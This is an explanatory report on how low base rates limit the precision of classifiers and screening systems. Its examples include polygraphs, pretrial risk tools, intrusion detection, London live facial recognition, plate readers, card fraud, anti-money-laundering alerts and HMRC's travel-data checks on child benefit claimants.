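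The example also assumes a better polygraph than the evidence supports. The National Research Council found a median figure of 86% in laboratory studies and expected real screening to do worse. *Appendix I*, from the National Academies Press, shows the effect of a lower figure when one person in 1,000 is lying. At a threshold that catches 20% of liars, a test with a figure of 90% wrongly flags 20 people for each liar it catches, while a test with a figure of 80% wrongly flags 104. The council thought polygraphs might still deter spies or prompt confessions, but those benefits come from people's belief in the test, not its precision.

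### When no threshold is high enough

In the bell-curve example, an operator can reach any precision by raising the threshold far enough, because the evidence keeps getting stronger as scores rise. With many real classifiers, precision has a limit. Suppose that one non-case in 10,000 gets the same scores as true cases, as a crime novelist's draft might if it reads like a real threat. Then no score can have a likelihood ratio above 10,000. Whatever the threshold, precision can't exceed about 50% at a prevalence of one in 10,000, or about 1% at one in a million.

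A similar limit applies when the false-positive rate is fixed. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), which is about errors in scientific research, calculates that a test with a 5% false-positive rate and perfect recall can reach at most 69% precision when one hypothesis in ten is true, and at most 17% when one in 100 is.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* shows that at a prevalence of 3%, a classifier needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to reach 50% precision and 97 to reach 75%. Tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial fall far short of even the lower figure. These requirements follow from arithmetic, so they apply equally to a neural network and to a judge's intuition.

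There is less evidence about actual tools. Pollanen calculates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8) for COMPAS, a widely studied commercial tool, from the records of 4,743 people in one Florida county. Of these people, 17.3% were later arrested for a violent offence, and 47% of the "high risk" flags were correct. At a prevalence of 3%, the same ratio would give a precision of 12%.

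A ratio of 4.3 applies to one threshold, and a stricter one might do better. Pollanen replies that a stricter threshold would flag very few people and miss most true cases. A rough calculation supports this. When the most widely used newer tool compares a person who goes on to reoffend violently with one who doesn't, it ranks the first higher only about 65% of the time. If its scores followed bell curves like those in the worked example, a threshold strict enough for 50% precision would catch fewer than one in 700 million true cases. Real scores don't follow bell curves that far out, but a tool this weak has no useful threshold at that precision.

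The data have two other weaknesses. They count arrests, which depend on policing as well as behaviour, and they cover only people whom judges released. If the people kept in jail were more dangerous, the true prevalence would be higher and the required ratio lower. Pollanen points out that even doubling the prevalence to 6% would leave the required ratio at about 16, well above what current tools achieve.

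The paper also argues that heavy policing lowers the limit for some groups. Many tools count past arrests and similar records, which build up faster in heavily policed areas, even among people who will never be violent. In a deliberately simple model with invented numbers, two groups have the same rate of violence (3%) and recall (62%). The false-positive rate is 1.1% in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed group, so precision is 64% in the first and 11% in the second. In the Florida data, the false-positive rate was 4.9% for white defendants and 14.2% for Black defendants, which fits the argument but doesn't prove that policing caused the gap.

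### Why extreme thresholds are hard to trust

A high threshold may look fine on paper and still fail, because so few test examples score near it. In the worked example, only one non-case in 60,000 scores above 4.15. A test on 10,000 non-cases would probably contain none, so the developers would have to guess how the curve continues beyond their data. (A later section covers how many examples it takes to prove that an error rate is low.)

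Small errors in that guess have large effects on precision. Suppose the non-cases' scores are spread 10% more widely than the developers think. At 1% prevalence and a threshold of 2.33, precision would be 31% instead of 43%. At 0.01% prevalence and a threshold of 4.15, it would be 13%.

Predicted probabilities have the same problem. Suppose a classifier was built on a collection in which half the items are true cases. The table shows what its predictions mean in a pool where 0.01% of items are true cases.

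| Prediction on the balanced collection | Probability at 0.01% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

An operator with a 10% cut-off has to distinguish a probability of 99.9% from one of 99.99%, and few classifiers are calibrated that finely. Elkan notes that the common naive Bayes classifier ranks items well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and suggests finding its threshold by experiment.

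The probabilities don't have to be accurate over the whole scale, though. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier supports the best decision at a given cut-off if each item's true probability is on the same side of the cut-off as its score. If prevalence is uncertain, the probabilities need to be accurate over a range of cut-offs rather than at just one.

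The operator can check the threshold by investigating a sample of items that score just above and just below it and seeing what share are true cases. In the ten-million-message example, about 500 of the added messages score within 0.1 of their cost-rule threshold of 3.86, and roughly 11% of them should be true cases. If only 2% are, the threshold is too low. With this check, the operator doesn't have to guess the shape of the curve, but it works only if investigators can determine whether each item is a true case.

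### What if nobody can agree on the costs?

Every threshold implies some number of wrongly accused customers that is as bad as one missed fraudster, even if the operator can't say what it is. A popular default is the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this default treats a missed case as being as bad as (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence wrong flags. That is three wrong flags at a prevalence of 25% but 9,999 at 0.01%, a ratio few people would choose on purpose. In the worked example, Youden's index would set the threshold at 1.5 whatever the prevalence, and at 0.01% only about one flag in 700 would be right.

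When individuals choose their own thresholds, their false-positive rates can vary widely. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which technicians at 17 bases looked for cracks in the same 149 pieces of metal. Among the 121 who used ultrasound, false-positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, offers a way to proceed without an agreed cost. It calculates a classifier's net benefit at many different cut-offs:

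net benefit = (correct flags ÷ pool size) − (wrong flags ÷ pool size) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The lowest probability at which someone would act is t. Someone with a t of 10% would accept at most nine false flags to find one true case. Analysts plot the classifier's net benefit against t and compare the curve with those for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. If one option is best at every t that reasonable people might choose, they don't need to agree on a single value.

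As an example, the table gives net benefit for the widened pool of ten million messages. Net benefit is counted in finds because it is not divided by pool size. The strict option uses the separate thresholds of 2.33 and 4.15.

| One find is worth | Threshold of 2.33 for everyone | Strict threshold for the added group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong flags | −18,496 | 644 |
| 20 wrong flags | −3,499 | 817 |
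| 100 wrong flags | 500 | 863 |
| 200 wrong flags | 1,000 | 869 |

The strict option is better for anyone who thinks finding a true case is worth fewer than about 158 wrong flags. Someone who says 5 and someone who says 100 should therefore both choose it. Disagreement about the figure affects the choice only if someone puts it above about 158.

Some analysts prefer a single summary score, such as the Brier score, to a curve. Critics objected that the Brier score averages over every possible cut-off, including ones no doctor would accept. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) addresses this objection with a version that averages only over a plausible range of cut-offs, such as 5% to 20%.

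Decision curves leave some disputes unresolved. Net benefit depends on prevalence, so a curve drawn from a test set with many true cases doesn't apply to a population where they are rare until someone recalculates it. The method also adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people, and those who choose the range of cut-offs are rarely the ones who get wrongly flagged.

Still, a rough range for the cut-off is sometimes enough. Pollanen cites a survey in which US federal judges put "clear and convincing evidence", the standard of proof federal law sets for jailing a defendant as dangerous before trial, at a probability of about 75% on average. That implies that jailing a harmless person is three times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. Others may put the cut-off at 50% or even 30%. At a prevalence of 3%, only 6–16% of "high risk" flags are right, so under any of these cut-offs the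 flag alone should not be enough to jail someone.

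## What happens in police face searches and other security screening?

Computer security researchers recognized the base-rate problem early. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's activity logs and raises an alarm when it detects a possible break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) calculates how low such a system's false-alarm rate must be for its alarms to be useful.

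Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users that produced about a million log records a day. If there are two attempted break-ins a day and each leaves traces in about ten records, about 20 records in a million contain traces of an attempt, a prevalence of 0.002%. The table applies the precision formula to that prevalence.

| False-positive rate | Precision at 100% recall | Precision at 70% recall |
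|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |

Only in the last row is an alarm more likely to be real than false, so Axelsson concluded that a system would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. The false-positive rate limits the whole system because, as with the agency's classifier, better recall helps little when true cases are so rare. In the last row, raising recall from 70% to 100% increases the chance that an alarm is real by only nine percentage points. Axelsson doubted that even detectors built from explicit rules, generally thought the least prone to false alarms, could reach 1 in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the break-ins.

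There would be few enough alarms for one person to check. Axelsson worried that the officer would stop checking, because people who keep finding nothing soon learn to ignore the alarm. He cites burglars' lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when false alarms have made the guards careless.

Axelsson says his daily volumes are assumptions. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log records while break-ins would not increase as fast. If the same site produced 100 million records a day and still had two break-ins, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 10 million to keep the same precision.

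### A face search grows in two directions

Live facial recognition (LFR) compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a gallery of photos of people the police are looking for. The police call this gallery a watchlist. Scanning more people or adding more photos widens the search and gives the software more chances to mistake a passerby for someone on the watchlist.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, sets out the usual model in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. Most programs search a gallery by comparing the new face with each stored photo in turn. Each comparison of two different people has some small chance of a false match, so

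expected false matches = searches × gallery size × false match rate per comparison

This approximation works when false matches are rare. The exact chance that one search produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of photos.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publish a record of every deployment, and the 2026 records imply roughly one false alert per 5 billion comparisons. The table shows how many false alerts that rate would produce in larger searches.

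| Faces scanned | Photos in gallery | Expected false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 18,000 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 18,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 2,000 |

A bigger gallery doesn't always lower precision, though. If the people added are as likely to walk past the camera as those already listed, correct alerts increase in proportion to false ones and precision stays the same. Precision falls when the added people are less likely to pass the camera. For example, a list of people wanted in south London would lose precision in Croydon if the police added everyone wanted in Scotland.

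The model doesn't apply to every program. According to NIST, a significant minority don't work by separate comparisons, and some of these adjust their scores to keep the chance of a false match the same at any gallery size. For those programs, the last two rows of the table would look like the first two. Only a trial with galleries of different sizes can show whether a given program's chance of a false match grows with the gallery.

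### London's streets

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, reports that 2,067 were true. The other ten were false, so precision was 99.5%.

Those ten errors were 0.0003% of all the faces scanned but 0.48% of the alerts, a rate about 1,500 times as high. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the per-face rate. That rate estimates a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged, but an officer deciding how to approach someone the system has just flagged needs the per-alert rate. Both rates were low in London, but a per-face rate can be just as low when every alert is wrong.

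The Met exceeded Axelsson's limit for two reasons. Its false-positive rate was about 1 in 315,000, about a third of the rate he called for, and correct alerts came once in about 1,500 faces, which is more than 30 times as common as the suspicious records in his example. The system's alerts were less reliable in 2020, when South East Londoner (2025) reports that 87.5% of them were false, though that percentage is probably based on only a handful of alerts.

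Results since then are similar. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists nearly 300 deployments up to 16 October. In total, these covered about 4.65 million faces and produced about 2,880 alerts. Seventeen alerts were confirmed false, or one per 273,000 faces. About 60 more are marked as true but unconfirmed, or are not classified. If all of these were false, precision would still be about 97%.

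"True" here means only that the person was on the watchlist. The 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests, so precision was 46% if a true case means someone the police should arrest. Many of the other people flagged were on the list because a court had put conditions on them, and officers wanted to check that they were complying. Which measure matters depends on why each person was on the list, but a single "accuracy" figure combines people listed for arrest with people listed for checks.

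### The railway pilot

British Transport Police, which covers the railways, began its own facial recognition trial at London stations in February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the force also told Jaffer that no alert had led to a confirmed match (*'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, 2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end of September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests from the system.

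The fixed cameras that the Metropolitan Police tried in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026 are a closer comparison than the whole of London. The figures come from the force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026).

| | Met, one year | Met, Croydon fixed cameras | Railway pilot, to June | Railway pilot, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
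| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | over 470,000 | over 330,000 | over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faces per false alert | 315,000 | 470,000 | 330,000 | 500,000 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | at least 173 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 99.5% | at least 99.4% | 0% | 0% |

The Croydon figure assumes that each of the 173 arrests there followed a correct alert. A passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged was about equally low in all four columns, yet precision is nearly perfect in two and zero in the other two.

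A single alert is very little evidence about precision. A system whose alerts were right 97% of the time would still get its first one wrong 3% of the time, so the pilot can't rule out even 97% precision. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because one false alert in 500,000 faces is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from one in 90,000 to one in 20 million.

The absence of correct alerts is much stronger evidence. At the Met's average rate, scanning 500,000 faces should have produced about 330 correct alerts. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so something about the pilot must have been different.

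British Transport Police told Jaffer that they had set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people, but they give the figure as 0.64, which the Met also used at every deployment in 2026. The threshold therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two forces' results. Their software seems much the same too. British Transport Police (2026) use NeoFace M40, made by the Japanese company NEC, and the Met helped to commission independent tests of that algorithm.

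The station setting is a weak explanation for the railway pilot's low number of correct alerts. Met cameras near King's Cross, Waterloo, London Bridge and Paddington stations scanned about 120,000 faces over eight deployments in 2026 and raised about 40 correct alerts. At that rate, the railway pilot should have had around 170. The crowds on a station concourse and in the street outside differ somewhat, but they overlap a good deal.

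The watchlist is therefore the most likely cause. The Met's watchlist contained between 14,874 and 18,800 entries in 2026. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes lists of "several hundred to a few thousand entries". These lists cover people already known for offending on the railway, and the British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) restricts them mainly to serious offences, crimes with a victim, and violence against women. During the pilot, the force also left out people wanted only by other forces.

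The pilot provides some direct evidence that the list was too narrow. Officers at these deployments arrested four people wanted by other forces, without help from the cameras. Wanted people were evidently passing through the stations, but they weren't on the list.

List size may not fully explain why the pilot raised no correct alerts. If the list had 2,000 entries instead of 18,000, and listed people were as likely to appear as in the Met's deployments near stations, the pilot should still have raised about 19. With 500 entries, it should have raised about five, so zero would still be unusual. Either the people on the list were less likely to come through the stations than the force expected, or the cameras missed some of them. The force warns in its policy that crowding can cause missed matches as well as false alerts. Recall is unknown because nobody counted the listed people who walked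 by unnoticed. The force could measure it by putting some of its own staff on a test list and having them walk through the station.

A short list should also produce fewer false alerts. At the Met's rate per comparison, NIST's formula gives about 0.2 false alerts for 2,000 entries and 500,000 faces. The single error was therefore either slightly bad luck or a sign that concourse images are harder to match, and one event isn't enough to tell which.

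Results from other forces also suggest that a moderately short list can work. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) includes five deployments in Manchester's city centre that used lists of about 9,000 entries, half as many as the Met. They scanned roughly 114,000 faces and raised 55 alerts, none of them recorded as false. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) reports that a three-day search with 1,942 entries at the ferry port of Holyhead in Wales raised no alerts. But it scanned only 2,038 faces, which would produce just one or two alerts even at the Met's rate.

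The British Transport Police has since extended its trial until November and added Underground stations, according to its *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* (2026). If the watchlist stays the same, there is little reason to expect better results from scanning more faces.

### Correct alerts depend on the street

The Met's deployments all used the same threshold and similar watchlists, so they show how much the share of people on a watchlist varies from place to place. The table adds up the 2026 records for some frequently used sites. It counts an alert as correct unless the police recorded it as false.

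| Site | Deployments | Faces | Correct alerts | Correct alerts per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finsbury Park | 4 | 32,000 | 55 | 17 |
| Lewisham | 6 | 67,000 | 74 | 11 |
| Wood Green | 5 | 97,000 | 83 | 8.5 |
| Croydon, North End | 30 | 621,000 | 420 | 6.8 |
| Oxford Circus | 4 | 152,000 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Leicester Square | 4 | 111,000 | 18 | 1.6 |

The West End sites at the bottom attract shoppers and tourists from around the world, few of whom are on a London police list. Finsbury Park has about ten times as many correct alerts per face as Leicester Square. The alert rate varies even more between single days, from 15 alerts among 4,324 faces at Wood Green on 16 September to one among 28,189 at Leicester Square on 6 August.

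Some of that variation probably comes from how the police estimate the number of faces. In May, a session at Wood Green produced 19 alerts from 31,385 faces. In September, a session there that was only a quarter shorter produced nearly as many alerts from a seventh of the faces. A change in the cameras or the counting seems likelier than such a large drop in the number of shoppers.

Even at Leicester Square, enough people on the watchlist pass the cameras for good precision. With one false alert per 273,000 faces, correct alerts there would have to become about 44 times rarer before half of all alerts were wrong. The Met has a far larger margin than the employers in the polygraph example, who could not find a usable threshold. It would lose much of that margin if it moved the cameras to quiet suburbs or cut the watchlist as drastically as the railway police did.

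### Who gets the false alerts?

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the Met's year of results were Black. The force said the sample was very small and any demographic imbalance was "not statistically significant", as quoted in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025).

Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time, and if a third were, about 0.3% of the time. If the share matched London's population, which is about 13.5% Black, it would almost never happen. The true share was probably higher than that, because Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026) reports that more than half of the Met's 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations. But it would have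 to be around half for chance to be a plausible explanation.

This kind of imbalance can arise even if the software isn't biased. NIST's model uses a separate false match rate for each pair of demographic groups, because software more easily confuses people of the same sex, age and origin. The number of false alerts in a group therefore depends on the software, how often the group's members are scanned, and how many similar people are in the gallery.

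Suppose two groups pass a camera in equal numbers, and the software is equally accurate for both and never confuses someone in one group with someone in the other. If three quarters of the watchlist belongs to one group, that group will get three quarters of the false alerts. This can happen even when a test, such as the independent testing the Met refers to, finds the software equally accurate for everyone. Police could check for it by publishing the ethnic make-up of the people scanned and of the watchlist alongside the false alerts.

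Choosing sites for their precision makes the burden more uneven. The Met sends its cameras to crime hotspots, where they find more wanted people per face, so the same innocent residents walk past them repeatedly. Thirty of the deployments up to mid-October were on Croydon's North End. Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the technology falls unevenly on the city's communities and adds to the force's long record of discrimination. A resident's chance of a false alert on any one walk is tiny, but it isn't the same for everyone, since a person who looks like someone on the list may trigger an alert each time.

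### The police case and the critics' case

The police point mainly to the arrests. More than a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests involved suspected violence against women and girls, and one man arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years. Another alert led officers to a registered sex offender who was using a private browser to hide his search history, in breach of a court order. He went to prison. The force argues that finding such people by ordinary means takes much more officer time.

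The harm from the ten false alerts was slight by comparison. Officers decided not to stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. None was arrested. If those conversations are the only harm, more than 340 correct alerts for each one is a very good trade-off by the rule used earlier for thresholds.

In February 2024 a police facial recognition camera near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson with a wanted man. Officers held him for 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, even though he showed them several identity documents, according to South East Londoner. Thompson and Big Brother Watch took the Metropolitan Police to court and lost. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 total arrests by the time of the ruling.

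Critics mostly object to the scanning itself, and better precision would not change that. Big Brother Watch argues that checking over three million faces treats everyone as a suspect, and that Parliament has never passed a specific law to govern the practice. The group also points out that most people flagged weren't wanted for arrest. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) adds that police have not released the full evaluation of the Croydon cameras, and reports that 2.2 million scans in Essex over two years led to 117 arrests. That is about one arrest per 19,000 faces, compared with one per 3,300 in London.

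Both sides also choose the error rate that suits them. Police forces quote errors per face scanned, which would stay low even if the system never found anyone. Big Brother Watch (2026) quotes errors per alert, and its "100% fail rate" for the railway pilot rests on a single alert. The stronger criticism is that the pilot cost £320,000 and scanned half a million people without finding anyone on its list. The railway police say crime fell during the deployments, but they attribute this to the whole operation, including the extra officers on the concourse.

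Opinion polls don't settle the argument either. The Met cites a survey in which 85% of Londoners backed its use of the technology to find serious offenders and people at risk. In another survey, commissioned by a face-verification company, 70% supported some police use and two thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, so many people evidently hold both views.

### Searching millions of photos for one face

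Detectives also use face recognition to identify an unknown suspect from a picture, often a still from a shop's security camera. They search a gallery of mugshots, driving-licence photos or pictures taken from the web. The gallery may contain millions of faces, and the largest commercial one contains tens of billions. Only one person can be the right match, and that person may not be in the gallery.

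Many of these systems return a ranked list of the closest candidates, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, the list looks the same as usual, but every name on it is wrong. A similarity threshold would let the system return no candidates, but operators often have to set it low when the image is blurred.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the results depend on the gallery. It assumes that the software recognises the culprit 80% of the time if the gallery contains their photo. It also assumes a false match rate of one in 10 million, which is hundreds of times worse than the Met's because the image is poor.

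| Photos in gallery | Chance that the culprit is included | Expected correct matches | Expected false matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60% | 0.48 | 1 | 32% |
| 10 million | 10% | 0.08 | 1 | 7% |
| 10 million | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 0.32 | 0.01 | 97% |

The last row is a gallery of local people with relevant records. It is less likely to include the culprit than the largest gallery in the first row, but a match from it means far more. (One expected false match doesn't mean that each search produces exactly one. By the exact formula, 63% of searches in the larger gallery would produce at least one, and some would produce several.)

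Searches like these led to the known wrongful arrests in the United States, including those of Alain Vizcay Osorio and Angela Lipps. In a case from Jacksonville Beach, Florida, software reported a 93% match between Robert Dillon and restaurant camera footage of a man accused of trying to lure a child. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state. Police arrested him in 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The 93% was a similarity score. To turn it into a probability of guilt, an investigator would need to know how many other people in the gallery could have scored as high and how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery.

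A search of millions of photos also makes its mistakes look convincing, because it selects the innocent person who most resembles the culprit. In Detroit, face-search software suggested Robert Williams as a match for a shop thief, and a security contractor who had only seen the shop's video then picked him out of a photo line-up. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed. Williams was in the line-up because he looked like the thief, so the contractor's choice added little new evidence. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

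The London system differs in ways that have little to do with software quality. Its watchlist is hundreds of times smaller than a gallery of 10 million, its cameras get clearer images, and an officer can ask the flagged person for identification on the spot. An American detective may get a warrant for someone hundreds of miles away, who first hears of the match when officers arrive to arrest them.

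### Number plates and "suspicious" journeys

Automatic number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles and check each plate against a "hot list" of plates from stolen or wanted vehicles. A misread plate raises a false alert only if the wrong number is on the list, so false alerts increase with both the number of plates scanned and the length of the list, as they do in face searches.

Suppose that a city's cameras read a million plates a day and get 1% of them wrong, and that one in 2,000 possible numbers is on the list. The 10,000 misread plates would produce about five false alerts a day. If 20 listed vehicles pass the cameras and the system reads all but one correctly, precision is about 79%. On roads where only one vehicle in a million is listed, precision is about 17%, even though the cameras work equally well.

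A flag can also be wrong when the camera has read the plate correctly. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers ordered a family with young children out of their car at gunpoint because its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from another state. In San Francisco in 2009, a plate reader misread a digit, and officers held an innocent driver, Denise Green, at gunpoint. A false alert from a plate reader can do far more harm than a five-minute conversation in Croydon, so acting on a plate reader's alert needs a higher standard of evidence.

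Some plate searches don't check plates against a list. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was using plate readers across the country to find drivers whose journeys looked suspicious. An algorithm flags cars based on where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Local police may then stop the driver for a minor traffic offence and look for evidence of smuggling.

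Picking out smugglers by their journeys is much harder than checking whether a plate is on a hot list, because many innocent people make odd journeys. Suppose that one in 10,000 of 10 million drivers is a smuggler, and that the algorithm flags half of the smugglers and only one in 1,000 innocent drivers. It would flag 500 smugglers and about 10,000 other people, a precision of about 5%. The false-positive rate here is a guess, and the real one may well be higher. To measure it, the agency would have to record every stop that found nothing, along with the flag that prompted it.

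## What happens when fraud checks are run on everyone?

Banks and benefits offices often check everyone they deal with, whereas police choose where to put a camera and whom to put on a watchlist. A card company scores every payment, a bank monitors every account for signs of money laundering, and a benefits office can compare every claim with other government records.

| | Card payments | Money laundering | Welfare |
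|---|---|---|---|
| What gets checked | Each payment | Accounts and transfers | Each claim |
| What usually raises the flag | Learned models, plus some fixed rules | Mostly fixed rules, with learned models spreading | Mostly fixed rules that compare records |
| Prevalence | About 0.015% of payments | Unknown | 2% of child benefit spending, about 10% of universal credit spending |
| Typical harm from a wrong flag | A declined payment | A closed account | A stopped benefit |

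A learned model works out from past cases which patterns suggest fraud, while a person writes a fixed rule, such as "flag any claimant with savings above £16,000". The card figure comes from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which counted about 15 fraudulent payments in every 100,000 made with European cards in the first half of 2023. The child benefit figure is a 2024–25 estimate by HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, from the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The figure for universal credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes, is the government's estimate for the same year. Both welfare figures are shares of money, not of claims, and include honest mistakes.

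### Card payments

Card fraud is far rarer than benefit overpayment, yet card companies tolerate their false alarms without much difficulty. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) cites industry estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year.

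These two estimates are surprisingly consistent. If 0.015% of payments are fraudulent and a model catches 70% of them, 20% precision requires it to wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,400 legitimate payments. Someone who makes 400 card payments a year would then have about a 15% chance of having at least one legitimate payment refused that year.

Wedge and colleagues trained a model on features that describe each card's history, since a large furniture purchase may be normal on one card and very odd on another. On 1.85 million new payments from a large bank, the model produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system. If recall stayed the same, that reduction would raise precision from 20% to about 35%.

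Operators can reasonably accept four wrong flags for each correct one because a wrong flag does little harm and is easy to reverse. The bank can text the customer to ask whether the payment was genuine, and the customer can try again a minute later. The bank also learns quickly whether a payment was fraudulent, either from the customer's answer or when someone disputes a payment they don't recognise. This lets it retrain its model when fraudsters change their methods.

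*The Firm's Bayes Problem*, by the blogger wildetruth, objects that a bank that blocks a payment outright never sees what would have happened, so its records include outcomes only for the payments it let through. Asking the customer avoids much of this problem. It doesn't help a traveller whose only card stops working at a hotel desk, but such cases are a small part of the total.

### Money-laundering alerts

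Customers usually can't clear up a money-laundering alert on their account with a text message. US law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them, and the truth may come out years later in court or not at all.

The customer may lose the account. Around 80% of banks in communities near the US border with Mexico had closed at least one account over money-laundering concerns, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018). The figure doesn't measure how many customers lost accounts. The region has a high risk of money laundering, but people there also use more cash than elsewhere, and heavy cash use can look suspicious.

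Nobody knows what share of accounts or transactions involves money laundering. The United Nations' often-quoted estimate that criminals launder 2–5% of world GDP each year measures only the amount of money. For illustration, wildetruth assumes that one transaction in 5,000 is suspicious and that a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On a million transactions, the filter would raise 50,180 alerts, and 190 of them would be correct, a precision of about 0.4%.

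Real alerts go through two stages of checking, first by banks and then by law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed US banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports with the government. That is about one report for every 25 alerts, though one report can cover several alerts. Among the banks that tracked what happened next, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports.

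Multiplying the two percentages suggests that only about one alert in 600 interests an investigator, but this is a poor estimate of precision. Investigators can read a report without contacting the bank that filed it, and a report that nobody follows up may still describe a real crime. wildetruth infers that 90–95% of the people banks flagged were probably innocent, which the data don't establish. The Institute also represents large banks, which have an interest in showing that their reporting duties are wasteful.

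Defenders of the system cite figures that resemble recall rather than precision. More than 87% of the cases that US tax investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related bank filing, and 16–40% of FBI investigations were linked to one, depending on the crime (ABA Banking Journal). The IRS says that banks' reports of large cash transactions often serve as evidence. But financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, along with 20.5 million routine cash reports. If 10,000 investigations a year each drew on ten suspicious activity reports, they would use about 2% of those filed.

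The outcome data that could answer this question don't exist. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) was still recommending that the Justice Department work out how to produce government-wide figures on the outcomes of investigations.

More monitoring has produced more reports. Banks filed about 163,000 in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. Regulators, police and banks told the GAO that reports rose mainly because automated systems flag far more unusual activity than staff do, and because penalties against a few banks made others more careful. The effect of the penalties fits Takáts's argument that heavy fines make banks report too much.

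The best public evidence on whether machine learning has improved precision comes from Norway. *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built with data from DNB, the country's largest bank. The model outperformed the bank's existing method at picking out transactions that deserved a report. Jullum and colleagues also found that models can do worse if developers train them without the alerts that staff investigated and then dismissed. Those alerts involve innocent transactions that look suspicious, and without them a model doesn't learn to tell such transactions from real cases.

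Google advertises larger gains. It says its software found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity at HSBC while cutting alerts by more than 60%. Both results measure a model against the decisions of bank staff. They are evidence that learned models can spare staff many alerts they would have dismissed anyway, but neither measures how many of the remaining alerts involve laundering.

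### Child benefit and the travel records

Almost seven million UK families receive child benefit. A parent who moves abroad normally loses the right to it, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a baby's birth and the child's sixteenth birthday. It therefore asked the Home Office, which holds airlines' passenger records, to look for claimants who had left the country and not come back. A fixed rule flagged claimants only if the records showed an absence of at least 12 weeks.

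HMRC ran a pilot between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The travel records matched 4,262 of them. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that each person was still working in Britain. That check cleared 527 people before anyone contacted them, and other checks removed 79. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked for proof of residence. It judged 61% of them ineligible.

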